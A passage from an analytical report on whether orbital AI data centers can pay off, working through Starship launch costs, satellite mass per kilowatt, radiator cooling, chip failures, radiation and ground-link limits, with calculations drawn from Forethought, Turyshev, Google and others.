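The next flight won't settle the question of reuse either, because it will use a new ship. *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場* (林, 2026) reports that Flight 16 will use Ship 43 and Booster 23, carry another 26 V3 satellites, and launch no earlier than December 16. A launch on that date would show that SpaceX is getting faster. *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026) calculates that it would come 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest gap yet. The two previous gaps were 46 and 66 days.

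### Why the heat shield matters so much

The ship returns from orbit at nearly 8 km per second, while the booster turns back a few minutes after liftoff at a small fraction of that speed. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the ship must shed well over ten times as much energy per kilogram of its mass as the booster. It does this by entering the atmosphere belly first, which heats its underside to more than 1,400°C. Tiles there protect the steel from the heat. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship.

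The heat shield affects three parts of the formula. It limits how many times a ship can fly, and it accounts for much of the work between flights, since someone has to inspect the tiles and replace the damaged ones. It also adds weight, which reduces the payload by the same amount.

Of these, the work between flights is the most likely to ruin the economics. The number of flights per ship matters less than one might expect. With boosters flying ten times and operations at $5 million, a ship that flew only three times would bring the cost down to $140 per kilogram, and five flights would bring it to about $113. Even flying the ship twice would be cheaper than discarding it after one flight. But on Forethought's numbers, if each reused ship needed $20 million more in repairs than the table allows, reusing it would save nothing over building a new one for $30 million.

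The Space Shuttle shows that reuse doesn't guarantee cheap launches. NASA recovered and reflew its orbiters for 30 years, but technicians had to check and repair thousands of heat tiles by hand after every mission. Orrerie puts the Shuttle at roughly $54,500 per kilogram, counting the whole cost of the program. SpaceX has some advantages over NASA, including a steel hull that tolerates more heat than the Shuttle's aluminum and no crew to protect on satellite launches.

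There is little public evidence so far about how Starship's tiles hold up. After Flight 13, a drone photographed them while the ship floated in the ocean. *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that about seven hours into Flight 15, before the ship had reentered, SpaceX said the heat shield was in good condition. The ship that the tower caught is much more informative, because engineers can now examine an entire heat shield on dry land after a return from orbit. How much of it they have to replace before that ship could fly again would be the first measurement of the number that the Aerospace Corporation and Forethought had to guess.

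### Would cheap launches mean cheap prices?

Some analysts doubt that Starship will change the launch market much, even if it works. Kasaboski (2026) concluded in *SpaceX's Starship*, a July 21 report for the consultancy Analysys Mason, that the rocket's effect on launch cadence and price "will be less than anticipated". Kasaboski argues that the satellite industry is overestimating this effect and that many satellite companies will face serious financial trouble as a result. The report examines how often Starship could fly and how much of that capacity SpaceX has already committed.

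It came out before Starship had reached orbit, but the part about prices has held up well, because Falcon 9's price history supports it. A price table from Live in the Future lists the rocket at $61.2 million, and the current list price is $69.75 million. Inflation could account for the whole increase, but SpaceX learned to fly a booster more than 30 times over those years, and a company under pressure from competitors would have cut its price. Orrerie also concludes that SpaceX kept the savings because nobody forced it to pass them on.

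Starship could easily repeat this. The space company Voyager disclosed a price of $90 million for one launch, which Live in the Future converts to $600 per kilogram for a 150-ton payload. If the launch cost SpaceX $14 million, Forethought's figure for early reusable Starships, SpaceX would keep $76 million. An economist quoted by Jones and colleagues expects New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket, to drive prices down. It may to some extent, but New Glenn discards its upper stage, and Forethought reports that Blue Origin shelved its work on making that stage reusable.

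A defender of Starmind could reply that none of this matters to SpaceX, because it launches its own satellites at cost. If a flight costs SpaceX $14 million, it pays $93 per kilogram while everyone else pays $600. High prices would even help SpaceX, since they would raise costs for any rival that wanted to put data centers in orbit.

Starmind would also help with a problem Jones and colleagues raise about very large rockets, which is that they are hard to fill. A Starship flight costs about the same whether it is full or half empty, so a half-empty one costs about twice as much per kilogram. They compare Starship to the Airbus A380, an airliner that worked well but was too big for most routes. With up to a million satellites to launch, SpaceX would have no trouble filling its rockets or flying each one often enough to spread out the build cost. Musk has called the constellation a "forcing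 function" for Starship.

The reply is right about prices, but it depends on SpaceX having flights to spare. If Starship can fly only a few dozen times a year, a flight that carries Starmind satellites can't carry a customer paying $90 million or the Starlink satellites that bring in most of the company's profit. The flight then costs SpaceX what it gives up by not selling it, which is much closer to $600 per kilogram than to $93. The cost to Starmind falls to the cost of the flight itself only when SpaceX can launch more often than its customers and Starlink require. Kasaboski's doubts about how often Starship will fly therefore matter more to the plan than his doubts about what SpaceX will charge.

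## How does a price per kilogram become a cost per kilowatt of computing?

Turning a launch cost into a cost of computing takes one multiplication:

**Launch cost per kilowatt = dollars per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt**

Halving a satellite's mass per kilowatt therefore cuts the launch cost per kilowatt as much as halving the launch price per kilogram. SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton for AI1 works out to 14.3 kg per kilowatt, while outside estimates for orbital data centers range from about 30 to 60 kg, with 40 kg a reasonable middle value. The table shows the launch cost per kilowatt for 14.3 kg and 40 kg at $1,500 per kilogram, which Forethought treats as today's cost, and at the three Starship costs in Forethought's scenarios.

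| Launch cost per kg | Per kW at 14.3 kg/kW | Per kW at 40 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $21,400 | $60,000 |
| $250 | $3,600 | $10,000 |
| $100 | $1,400 | $4,000 |
| $50 | $700 | $2,000 |

On the ground, the building, power equipment and cooling for a data center cost roughly $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, not counting chips. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching the heavier satellite would cost more than that, even without the cost of building it. At $50 per kilogram, launch is a minor expense for either satellite. Between those prices, the satellite's mass can matter more than the price per kilogram. For example, launching the lighter satellite at $250 per kilogram costs less than launching the heavier one at $100.

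### What a megawatt in orbit weighs

In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates the mass of each part of a satellite that delivers 1 MW to its chips. He adds 25% to that power for pumps, pointing, communications and power-conversion losses, so the panels have to supply 1.25 MW and the radiators have to shed the same amount as heat.

The calculation starts with the solar panels. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, and Turyshev assumes that a new panel converts 300 watts of that into electricity. Supplying 1.25 MW would then take about 4,170 square meters of panels if nothing were lost. Electrical losses of 8%, occasional shadow, and a 15% decline in output over the satellite's life raise the area to 5,640 square meters. A complete array, including supports and wiring, typically produces 100 watts per kilogram,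 so the panels weigh 16.9 tons.

Turyshev's base case is slightly optimistic because it assumes a dawn-dusk orbit without eclipses, and therefore no batteries. Running the chips through the seasonal shadow, which lasts up to about 20 minutes per orbit at 600 km, would take roughly 2.5 to 4.3 kg of batteries per kilowatt on Turyshev's battery assumptions. SpaceX could avoid most of this by slowing the chips down in shadow. It would have much less room to do so in an ordinary low orbit, where eclipses of up to 36 minutes occur on every orbit. The panels would also have to recharge the batteries between eclipses, so Turyshev's equations give about 27 kg of panels per kilowatt instead of 17, plus at least 4 to 8 kg of batteries. The extra mass per kilowatt is about as much as SpaceX allows for the whole of AI1, which helps explain why the company wants a sun-synchronous orbit.

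The radiators need 2,500 square meters of surface and weigh 12.5 tons, at 5 kg per square meter. Everything else adds 5 to 30 tons. The largest items are the packaging and plumbing around the chips (3 to 12 tons) and the structure (2 to 6 tons), followed by propulsion, radiation shielding and a margin for growth. The total is 34 to 59 tons for 1 MW, or 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt.

Turyshev uses a 1 MW satellite because it makes the physics easy to see, not because he expects anyone to build one soon. For a cluster of twenty 100 kW satellites, which is much closer to AI1, he gets about 49 kg per kilowatt. Around 5 kg of that is for separate satellites that relay data to the ground, which SpaceX plans to do with Starlink.

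Forethought's estimates are lighter for radiators and similar for panels:

| kg per kilowatt | Turyshev, base case | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 16.9 | 17.6 (Starlink V3 type) or 8.4 (lightweight) |
| Batteries | 0 | not given |
| Radiators | 12.5 | 5.7 (conservative) or 2.8 (median) |
| Everything else | 5–30 | roughly 20 |
| Total | 34–59 | about 44 (conservative) or 35 (median) |

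The table's totals for Forethought are inferred from its radiator figures. Forethought reports that radiators make up about 13% of the system's mass in its conservative scenario and 8% in its median one, and dividing the radiator mass by those shares gives totals of 44 and 35 kg.

*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of launching a 30.5 kW unit at $1.6 million, about half the cost of the unit without its chips. It takes Falcon 9's cost as $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram, so the unit would weigh around a ton, or 29 to 37 kg per kilowatt. Deutsche Bank's figures for general-purpose satellites in 2027 imply 45 kg per kilowatt. These analysts rely on some of the same existing hardware, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but all their estimates are at least twice SpaceX's figure.

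### The rule for breaking even

Turyshev's test for whether orbital computing can compete is that the cost of launching and building the satellite, plus communications and operations, must not exceed what the same capacity costs on the ground:

**(L + B) × m + K + O ≤ G**

*L* is the launch cost per kilogram and *B* is the cost of building and testing the satellite, also per kilogram. Multiplying their sum by the mass per kilowatt, *m*, gives dollars per kilowatt. *K* is the cost of communications with the ground and *O* is the cost of operations, both per kilowatt. *G* is the cost per kilowatt of a ground data center's building, power equipment and cooling. Chips don't appear because both sides need them. (A further condition limits how much data a job can exchange with the ground.)

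Setting *K* and *O* to zero gives the most that launch and construction together could cost per kilogram:

| Ground cost per kW | Launch + build per kg, at 40 kg/kW | Launch + build per kg, at 14.3 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $250 | $700 |
| $20,000 | $500 | $1,400 |
| $40,000 | $1,000 | $2,800 |

Turyshev calculated the 40 kg column, and the last column applies the same rule to SpaceX's mass figure. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications or operations lowers the allowance by $25 per kilogram for the heavier satellite and by $70 per kilogram for the lighter one.

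These allowances have to cover the satellite as well as its launch, so they are not targets for Starship alone. The satellite may cost more than the launch. Deutsche Bank estimates that AI1 costs about $13,000 per kilowatt without chips, or around $910 per kilogram using SpaceX's mass figure. That exceeds the first row's $700 allowance before launch is included. In the second row, it leaves $490 per kilogram for launch, which Starship could plausibly meet even without reusing the ship.

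The upper end of the ground range is probably too high for now. Nishball and colleagues put grid-connected data centers at $12,000 to $15,000 per kilowatt and sites that generate their own power at $15,000 to $20,000. But Turyshev's ground figure covers only equipment, not electricity, which a satellite doesn't have to buy. Five years of power would cost about $4,100 per kilowatt at the electricity price and usage Nishball and colleagues assume. Adding that to a ground cost of $12,000 to $20,000 and subtracting Deutsche Bank's $13,000 for the satellite leaves $3,100 to $11,100 per kilowatt for launch. SpaceX could then afford about $220 to $780 per kilogram at 14.3 kg per kilowatt, but only $80 to $280 at 40 kg.

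This rough check favors orbit because it leaves out failed chips and ignores that a building outlasts a satellite. The result also depends heavily on the mass. If Starship reaches $200 per kilogram, launch fits the budget easily with SpaceX's mass figure but may not with Turyshev's.

### What does 70 kW per ton count?

SpaceX's Starmind website doesn't say whether the figure uses AI1's peak power or its average, or whether the mass includes the chips.

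The figure more likely refers to peak power, which implies a satellite of 2.1 tons, or 18 kg for each kilowatt delivered on average. That interpretation is less useful, though, because AI1 apparently can't run at its peak for long. If the chips drew 150 kW, the panels' entire output according to Quartz, no power would be left for pumps, lasers or recharging the batteries.

The difference between peak and average power matters even more for the larger version Musk announced in July. If SpaceX again reached 70 kW per ton at the new peak of 250 kW, that satellite would weigh 3.6 tons, or 22 kg for each kilowatt of its 160 kW average. SpaceX would have to launch a quarter more mass for each kilowatt of steady computing than with the smaller version, even though peak power per ton would be the same.

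SpaceX and Turyshev assume similar panel areas. AI1's 600 square meters of solar panel come to 5 square meters per average kilowatt, close to Turyshev's 5.6. SpaceX's mass is lower because it assumes less weight per square meter. Turyshev's panels alone weigh 3 kg per square meter. The entire AI1, at 2.1 tons, weighs about 3 kg per square meter of panel and radiator combined, including the structure, the engines and possibly the chips.

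The Starlink V3 satellite provides a more concrete check, because AI1's design is partly based on it. According to Forethought, the V3 array produces 50.4 kW, covers 257 square meters and weighs 554 kg, or about 2.2 kg per square meter. At that weight per square meter, AI1's panels would weigh 1.3 tons. A radiator of 110 square meters, the size SpaceX gives for AI1, would add 260 to 400 kg at the weights Forethought assumes. That leaves about 450 to 590 kg of the 2.1 tons for the structure, propulsion, batteries, lasers and a full rack of AI computing. On the ground, such a rack weighs well over a ton, although much of that is frame and cabling that SpaceX could redesign or leave out.

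With the lighter panels in Forethought's optimized design, at 1.2 kg per square meter, the array would weigh about 700 kg and leave 1.0 to 1.2 tons for everything else, which is tight but believable. If SpaceX instead calculated its figure of 70 kW per ton from average power, the satellite would weigh only 1.7 tons, and V3-type panels plus a radiator would take up nearly all of that. The figure is therefore plausible for peak power with lighter panels than SpaceX flies today, but hard to believe for average power unless the mass excludes the chips. If it does exclude them, and the computing hardware weighs another ton, AI1 would need about 26 kg per average kilowatt.

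AI1 has far more array power per ton than any other satellite for which SpaceX has published comparable figures. A Starlink V3 weighs up to 2 tons, so its array supplies around 25 kW per ton of satellite, compared with 70 kW for AI1. SpaceX has a reasonable explanation for part of the gap. Musk described AI1 as "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links, without the complex antennas of a Starlink satellite, and TechSpot reports that SpaceX engineer Ian Dahl also called the design simpler for that reason. But in place of the antennas, AI1 has to carry a rack of chips and a much larger cooling system.

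The V3 array alone weighs 11 kg for each kilowatt it produces when new. Basenor's *SpaceX AI Sat Mini* gives SpaceX's longer-term goal as 100 kW of computing per ton, which allows 10 kg per kilowatt for the entire satellite. Reaching that goal would therefore require a lighter kind of panel, no matter how light the rest of the satellite is.

For AI1, 18 kg per kilowatt is a safer working figure than 14.3. Using it raises every launch cost in the lighter column of the first table by a quarter, so launch at $100 per kilogram would cost about $1,800 per kilowatt. The 18 kg figure still assumes that SpaceX meets its own target on the first version of a new satellite.

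### How a satellite sheds its heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a satellite has no air or water around it to carry that heat away, so it can only radiate it. AI1 would pump liquid past the chips and through deployable radiator panels. TechSpot considers ammonia a more plausible coolant than water.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount of heat a surface can shed:

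**Heat shed = emissivity × σ × area × temperature⁴**

Emissivity measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, and is about 0.9 for good white radiator paint. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The temperature is in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, so 20 °C is 293 K.

A radiator's heat output rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so warming it from 350 K to 385 K, a 10% increase, lets it shed the same heat with about a third less area. A hotter radiator can be smaller and lighter, but it can't be hotter than the chips it cools.

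Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* gives AI1's radiator area as 110 square meters but doesn't specify whether this is the size of the panels or the total surface of both faces. The Stefan-Boltzmann law can help settle which is meant. If the panels cover 110 square meters and radiate from both faces, they have 220 square meters of emitting surface. Dividing the chips' heat output by the emitting area, the emissivity and the Stefan-Boltzmann constant σ, then taking the fourth root, gives the temperature at which the radiator sheds heat as fast as the chips produce it.

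| Heat to shed | 110 m² of panel, both faces radiating | Same, with absorbed heat | 110 m² counting both faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 48 °C | 58 °C | 109 °C |
| 150 kW | 67 °C | 75 °C | 131 °C |

The column that includes absorbed heat is more realistic than the others, which omit it, because a radiator in orbit also picks up heat from the Sun and the Earth. That column uses Forethought's estimate of 137 watts per square meter of panel.

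Forethought reports that modern chips start to slow down at around 83 to 85 °C, and that liquid coolant usually has to be 15 to 25 °C cooler than the chip. It concludes that the coolant can be no warmer than about 40 to 60 °C. A radiator at 109 °C would be too hot to cool the chips, so SpaceX's 110 square meters almost certainly refers to the area of the panels, which radiate from both faces.

On that reading, the cooling system can handle the average power of 120 kW, with little to spare. At 150 kW the radiator is too hot for steady operation by Forethought's limits, though the satellite could run at peak for short periods while the coolant and metal warm up. The 120 kW also covers only the chips. If pumps and power conversion add about 25%, as Turyshev assumes, the satellite would have to shed 150 kW during normal operation. SpaceX may need less overhead than that, but by this calculation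 the radiator could handle only a little.

The larger AI1 would need a larger radiator, about 147 square meters, to shed 160 kW of average heat at the same temperature, and more area if the satellite has to hold its 250 kW peak for long.

Turyshev's radiator estimate needs two corrections, which work in opposite directions. He assumes a radiator temperature of 350 K (77 °C), which is hotter than Forethought considers practical. He acknowledges that this is high even before allowing for the temperature drop between chip and radiator. At 50 °C, his equation gives 3,900 square meters per megawatt and 19 kg per kilowatt instead of 12.5. But his area counts emitting surface, and a flat panel can emit from both faces. If his 5 kg per square meter refers to panel area, using both faces would halve the radiator's mass. With both corrections, the radiator would weigh around 10 kg per kilowatt, still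 most of what SpaceX allows for the whole satellite.

### Is cooling cheap or a dealbreaker?

Forethought finds that radiators would make up only about 2% to 5% of the total cost of an orbital data center. Nishball and colleagues call cooling "the largest structural constraint for orbital compute". Some of this disagreement comes from the difference between cost and size, since an inexpensive radiator can still determine how large, heavy and awkward the satellite is.

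Forethought's percentages also look small because expensive chips dominate the total. They correspond to about $2.2 billion per gigawatt in the conservative scenario and $0.7 billion in the median one, or 7% to 10% of the cost without chips. That would still be less than the roughly $3 billion it estimates for cooling on the ground. The result depends on radiators that are much lighter than any now in use:

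| Radiator | Heat shed per kg | Mass per kW of heat | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 13 W | 77 kg | In use |
| NASA carbon-composite panels | about 90 W | 11 kg | Tested on the ground |
| Turyshev, base case | 100 W | 10 kg | Estimate |
| Forethought, conservative (20 °C) | 175 W | 5.7 kg | Estimate |
| Forethought, median (40 °C) | 360 W | 2.8 kg | Estimate |

The figure for NASA's panels is Forethought's inference from tests at the agency's Marshall center, which measured the material's performance against ordinary metal fins.

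Critics often cite the International Space Station, whose radiators can shed only 70 kW, about half of what one AI rack produces. Nishball and colleagues estimate that these radiators cost $340 million to $500 million. They put the radiators' area at 325 square meters, while Tom's Hardware, citing the same firm, gives 422. On either figure, AI1 would have to shed five to seven times as much heat per square meter as the station does. If its radiators weighed as much per kilowatt as the station's, the cooling for its average load would weigh more than 9 tons.

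This shows that SpaceX can't reuse the old design, but it isn't good evidence that a better one is impossible. Nishball and colleagues note that the technology is 30 years old and that its price includes plenty of bloat. According to Forethought, the station's radiators also run cold, with ammonia leaving them at about −40 °C. At 48 °C, the same surface would radiate about 3.6 times as much heat, which would close most of the gap.

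Forethought's calculation of how much heat a radiator panel sheds is roughly sound, but it makes the small error of applying the paint's 9% absorption of sunlight to the Earth's infrared as well. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, which Turyshev's version of the equation accounts for. Correcting the error lowers the net heat shed at 20 °C by about 8%. Forethought also assumes that one face of the radiator is always in full sunlight. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit could avoid this by keeping the panel edge-on to the Sun, which would raise the net heat shed by more than the correction lowers it.

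The weight of the radiator is much less certain. Forethought assumes carbon-fiber panels 1 to 1.5 mm thick and adds 50% for pumps, pipes and fluid. Turyshev emphasizes that a real radiator also needs protection against micrometeoroids and debris. The chance of getting through a mission without a puncture falls exponentially with area and time. If a 10-square-meter radiator had a 90% chance of surviving five years unpunctured, a 110-square-meter one of the same design would have a 31% chance. Engineers therefore divide the radiator into sections and add valves so that one hole doesn't drain the whole system, but this adds mass. SpaceX lists redundant pumped loops and debris shielding for AI1 but hasn't published their weight.

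If lightweight radiators don't work out, the cost could be considerably higher than Forethought suggests. In its pessimistic case, radiators make up 60% of the system's mass, and it estimates that failing to improve on the station's design would add a little over $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch cost of $250 per kilogram. But at 77 kg per kilowatt, launching those radiators would cost about $19 billion per gigawatt. Even at $100 per kilogram, it would cost $7.7 billion, compared with Forethought's $3.5 billion.

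A failure that complete is unlikely, since NASA's ground tests already imply radiators about seven times better than the station's. At that performance, launching the radiators at $100 per kilogram would cost about $1.1 billion per gigawatt. Cooling therefore looks like a serious engineering problem, but if launch is cheap, it probably won't determine by itself whether orbital data centers make economic sense.

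Musk has dismissed the concern, telling SpaceNews in March that SpaceX already understands how to get rid of heat in orbit and citing its more than 10,000 Starlink satellites as proof. AI1 does draw on Starlink V3's thermal system. But a V3 array produces only about 50 kW, so a V3 satellite has to shed at most about 40% as much heat as AI1's chips would produce on average. No one has yet flown a radiator as light as Forethought assumes at the size an AI1 satellite needs.

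## How much do failed chips, short lives and slow links add?

A kilowatt of chips in orbit delivers less computing than a kilowatt on the ground, and the launch cost per kilowatt doesn't account for the difference. Failed chips in orbit aren't replaced as they are on the ground, so the panels, radiator and launch capacity that supported them go to waste. Satellites also wear out long before buildings do, and their communication links limit the work they can take on.

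### Chips that nobody can replace

Forethought estimates that an orbital data center would lose about 9% of its computing each year. The estimate is based on a cluster on the ground, where Meta's 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. That is about 17 failures a year for every 100 chips, so the 9% must include only about half of them, presumably the faults in the chips and their memory.

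If SpaceX launched 1 GW of chips and lost 9% of the working ones each year, it would have 0.91 GW after one year, 0.83 GW after two and 0.62 GW after five. Over the five years, the chips would deliver about 4.0 gigawatt-years of computing, compared with 5 for a ground site that replaced failed chips. SpaceX would need 25% more satellites to make up the difference.

Forethought adds more than that, raising the cost of launch and all non-chip hardware by 38%, which it rounds to 40% in its summary. It leaves out the chips because a ground operator has to buy replacements too. But 38% is the share of chips that have failed by the end of year five, and most of those did useful work first. In Forethought's middle scenario, with launch at $100 per kilogram, the 38% increase accounts for about $2.6 billion per gigawatt of a five-year total of $35 billion. A 25% increase would account for $1.7 billion.

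Forethought may also be counting too many solar panels. It makes the array about 50% larger to allow for cheap silicon cells that lose 8% of their output a year, but chips would fail too, so demand for power would fall at nearly the same rate. After five years the panels would produce 66% of their original power and the surviving chips would need 62%. SpaceX could therefore leave out most of the extra panels, a saving that Forethought mentions but didn't model.

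The failure rate matters more than either correction:

| Chips lost per year | Chips left after five years | Gigawatt-years delivered, out of 5 | Extra satellites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.4 | 13% |
| 9% | 62% | 4.0 | 25% |
| 20% | 33% | 3.0 | 66% |

The true failure rate in orbit could be lower than 9%, since some of Meta's failures may have been faults that a restart would clear, and a satellite has no dust or humidity. It could also be higher, because launch shakes the hardware and radiation can destroy a chip. Forethought is inconsistent about radiation. It includes radiation in the 9% in one passage, but says in another that the model leaves out chips lost to it. The 9% matches the rate on the ground, so it probably includes no real allowance for conditions in space.

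SpaceX could screen out weak chips by running them for weeks before launch, a practice known as burn-in. This would help a lot if most failures come early in a chip's life. Meta's data cover only 54 days, so they can't show whether the failure rate falls later. Burn-in can't prevent failures caused by launch, radiation or age.

Satellites could also carry spare chips. In a Google study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) call redundant provisioning the simplest solution. Spares can be expensive, though, because computing hardware costs nearly four times as much as everything else in Forethought's middle scenario, before the 38% increase. They also become outdated as newer chips are released. At a loss rate of 9% a year, a satellite that carried 72 chips and needed 64 would use up its spares in about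 15 months. Launching new satellites with newer chips is probably the better way to replace lost computing.

### Five years in orbit, twenty on the ground

Forethought spreads a satellite's cost over five years, about the life of a Starlink satellite, and the cost of a ground site's building, power and cooling equipment over 20 years. Chips go out of date equally fast in orbit and on the ground, but a building outlasts its chips, while a satellite's panels and radiators burn up with them.

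For example, a ground site that costs $15,000 per kilowatt and lasts 20 years costs $750 per kilowatt a year. A satellite that costs $13,000 per kilowatt before launch, Deutsche Bank's figure, and lasts five years costs $2,600 a year, about three and a half times as much. Including an 8% cost of capital raises the annual figures to about $1,530 and $3,260 and narrows the ratio to roughly two, because the ground site ties up money for longer. Neither comparison includes the electricity that the ground site has to buy.

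SpaceX could build longer-lasting satellites but has little reason to. Forethought reports that solar cells designed to survive 15 years or more in space cost $50 to $100 per watt, compared with $0.20 to $0.50 for ordinary silicon. It also expects new chips to do five to ten times as much work per watt every few years, so an old satellite would add little computing power. An operator might still keep one running past year five if it had propellant left, since with no electricity bill the computing would be almost free.

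Turyshev combines failures and obsolescence in one formula. Losing satellites at a rate of 10% a year for five years raises the cost of the computing delivered by 27%. If newer chips also erode the value of that computing by 20% a year, the increase is 93%. But chips on the ground lose value in the same way, and obsolescence alone would raise the cost by 58%, so failures make orbit only about 22% more expensive by comparison. This is less than 27% because failures mostly remove later years of work, when the chips are worth less.

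### What radiation does to AI chips

Radiation gradually damages a chip until it fails, and engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads. A single particle can also flip a bit and corrupt a calculation at any time.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested both effects for Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for clusters of satellites carrying its own AI chips, called TPUs. They ran AI workloads on the chips in a proton beam. The chips' memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, but one chip reached 15,000 rads without a permanent failure caused by the accumulated dose. That compares well with the 750 rads they expect over five years in orbit, but other estimates of the dose are much higher:

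| | Rads over five years |
|---|---|
| Google, low sun-synchronous orbit, 10 mm of aluminum | 750 |
| Turyshev, 600 km, a few millimeters of aluminum | about 5,000 |
| Forethought, 800 km, 10 mm of aluminum | 5,000–10,000 |

The margin therefore depends on altitude and shielding. The Starmind licence covers orbits up to 1,002 km. At 800 km, the dose Forethought estimates would take one to two years to pass the level at which memory malfunctioned in Google's tests. AI1's planned altitude of about 600 km looks much safer if the shielding is thick enough. Launching a 20 mm shell would cost $200,000 at $500 per kilogram, which Forethought calls cheap, but the shell would weigh 400 kg, nearly a fifth of AI1's likely mass.

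Bit flips are more frequent than permanent damage. At Google's expected dose, each chip would make about nine silent errors a year, meaning wrong results with no warning. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put this at one in 3 million inferences, assuming one inference per second, and consider it likely acceptable. Each chip would also have about three memory errors a year that it detects but can't correct, based on Google's measured rate of one per 10 million inferences. Forethought estimates only 0.01 to 0.1 of these per chip per year, but it also cites Google's rate, which is the better guide because it was measured.

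These errors would cause much more trouble in training than in inference. An error during inference usually spoils one answer at most, while a training run carries its results forward from step to step. If Nvidia's chips behave like Google's, 8,000 satellites with 72 chips each would produce a silent error somewhere every six seconds. Google's study does not establish how such errors would affect training.

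Software and redundancy can catch many errors. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends layers of protection, including error-correcting memory, saved checkpoints, checks on the output, and repeating only the critical calculations. Spacecraft often use a stricter method called lockstep, in which two chips do every calculation and compare results (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Using lockstep for everything would halve the satellite's useful computing.

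### What has run in orbit so far

The startup Starcloud launched the first H100 into orbit in November 2025. A month later, the satellite ran a version of Google's Gemini and trained nanoGPT, a very small language model. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, the main goal was to test whether such a powerful chip could work reliably in space. Forethought also reports that a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

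These missions show that modern AI chips can work in orbit, but not how often they fail. Even if a fifth of H100s died in orbit each year, a single one would have an 80% chance of surviving its first year. An Nvidia A6000 chip on a previous mission may not have survived launch. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Space-1*, a post on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni, reports that Starcloud's chief executive confirmed the failure.

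Starmind's hardware is only now appearing. Jewett (2026) reported on December 1, in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, that the two companies had redesigned Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform for space. The resulting computer, Kyber Galaxy, fits 72 graphics processors into about a third of the normal size and will launch in 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*. A few dozen of these satellites would carry thousands of chips, so a year of operation would give a much better estimate of the chip failure rate than any available today.

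### How much data can reach the ground?

In addition to its cost condition, Turyshev's test for orbital computing requires that a job exchange no more data with the ground than the satellite's links can carry. He measures the data exchanged in gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing.

In his example, a satellite has one laser link with a peak rate of 200 gigabits per second. A ground station is in view only 20% of the time, clouds sometimes block all four stations, and the link loses some time to overhead, so the average is about 26 gigabits per second. A 1 MW satellite with its chips 80% busy could therefore exchange 14.8 GB per kilowatt-hour. With the same link, a 10 MW satellite could exchange 1.48 GB per kilowatt-hour, and a 160 kW AI1 about 92 GB. The example assumes that satellites never wait for a ground station to be free. If ten AI1s shared each link, the limit would fall to about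 9 GB.

Chatbots use far less than this. If answering a prompt took 0.3 watt-hours and moved 20 kilobytes of text, a kilowatt-hour of computing would need only about 67 megabytes of traffic. Video would need much more, about 22 GB per kilowatt-hour if a 5-megabit-per-second camera feed were sent up for analysis by chips drawing 100 watts.

Data transfer can also be expensive. At one cent per gigabyte, transferring 15 GB per kilowatt-hour would cost about $1,050 a year for each kilowatt of chips, more than a ground data center would typically pay to power them. The chatbot's traffic would cost about $5 a year.

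Turyshev uses this limit, along with cost, to compare three kinds of orbital computing:

- **Processing data that is already in space.** A satellite that photographs the Earth can discard cloudy images and send down only the useful ones. Computing then reduces the traffic to the ground, which makes this the strongest early use.
- **Computing inside a communications network.** A relay satellite can store popular files or plan routes for data. The network already pays for the satellite, its pointing system and its ground links, so the computing has to cover only the extra cost.
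- **General computing for users on Earth.** Here orbit competes directly with ground data centers and has to match them on cost, data, reliability and lifetime all at once.

*Space-CIM* (2026), a paper on chips for satellites, predicts a similar progression from processing satellite data to full data-center work. Starmind would go straight to general computing, the hardest of the three, although its connection to Starlink would give it some of the advantages of a communications network.

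### Why training is harder than inference

Turyshev considers long training runs a reasonable fit for orbit if the data is already on board, because they need little contact with the ground. But his limit doesn't count traffic between satellites, and training a large model produces an enormous amount of it.

Van Berkel modeled the effect of slow links on training an AI model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each of 8,000 racks or satellites holds a full copy of the model and works on a different portion of the data. After every step, they must all average their changes before any can continue. The averaging speed depends on how fast one half of the network can send data to the other.

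| | Ground | Satellites in a cube | Satellites in a flat grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rate between halves | 28,800 TB/s | 10 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s |
| Training speed | 2,000 exaflops | about 5 exaflops | about 1 exaflop |

An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The chips do roughly 500,000 useful operations for each byte that crosses between the halves, so the data rates determine the two orbital speeds. The ground cluster's network is fast enough that the chips set the limit instead. Van Berkel calls the model crude, but a gap of 400 to 2,000 times leaves a lot of room for error.

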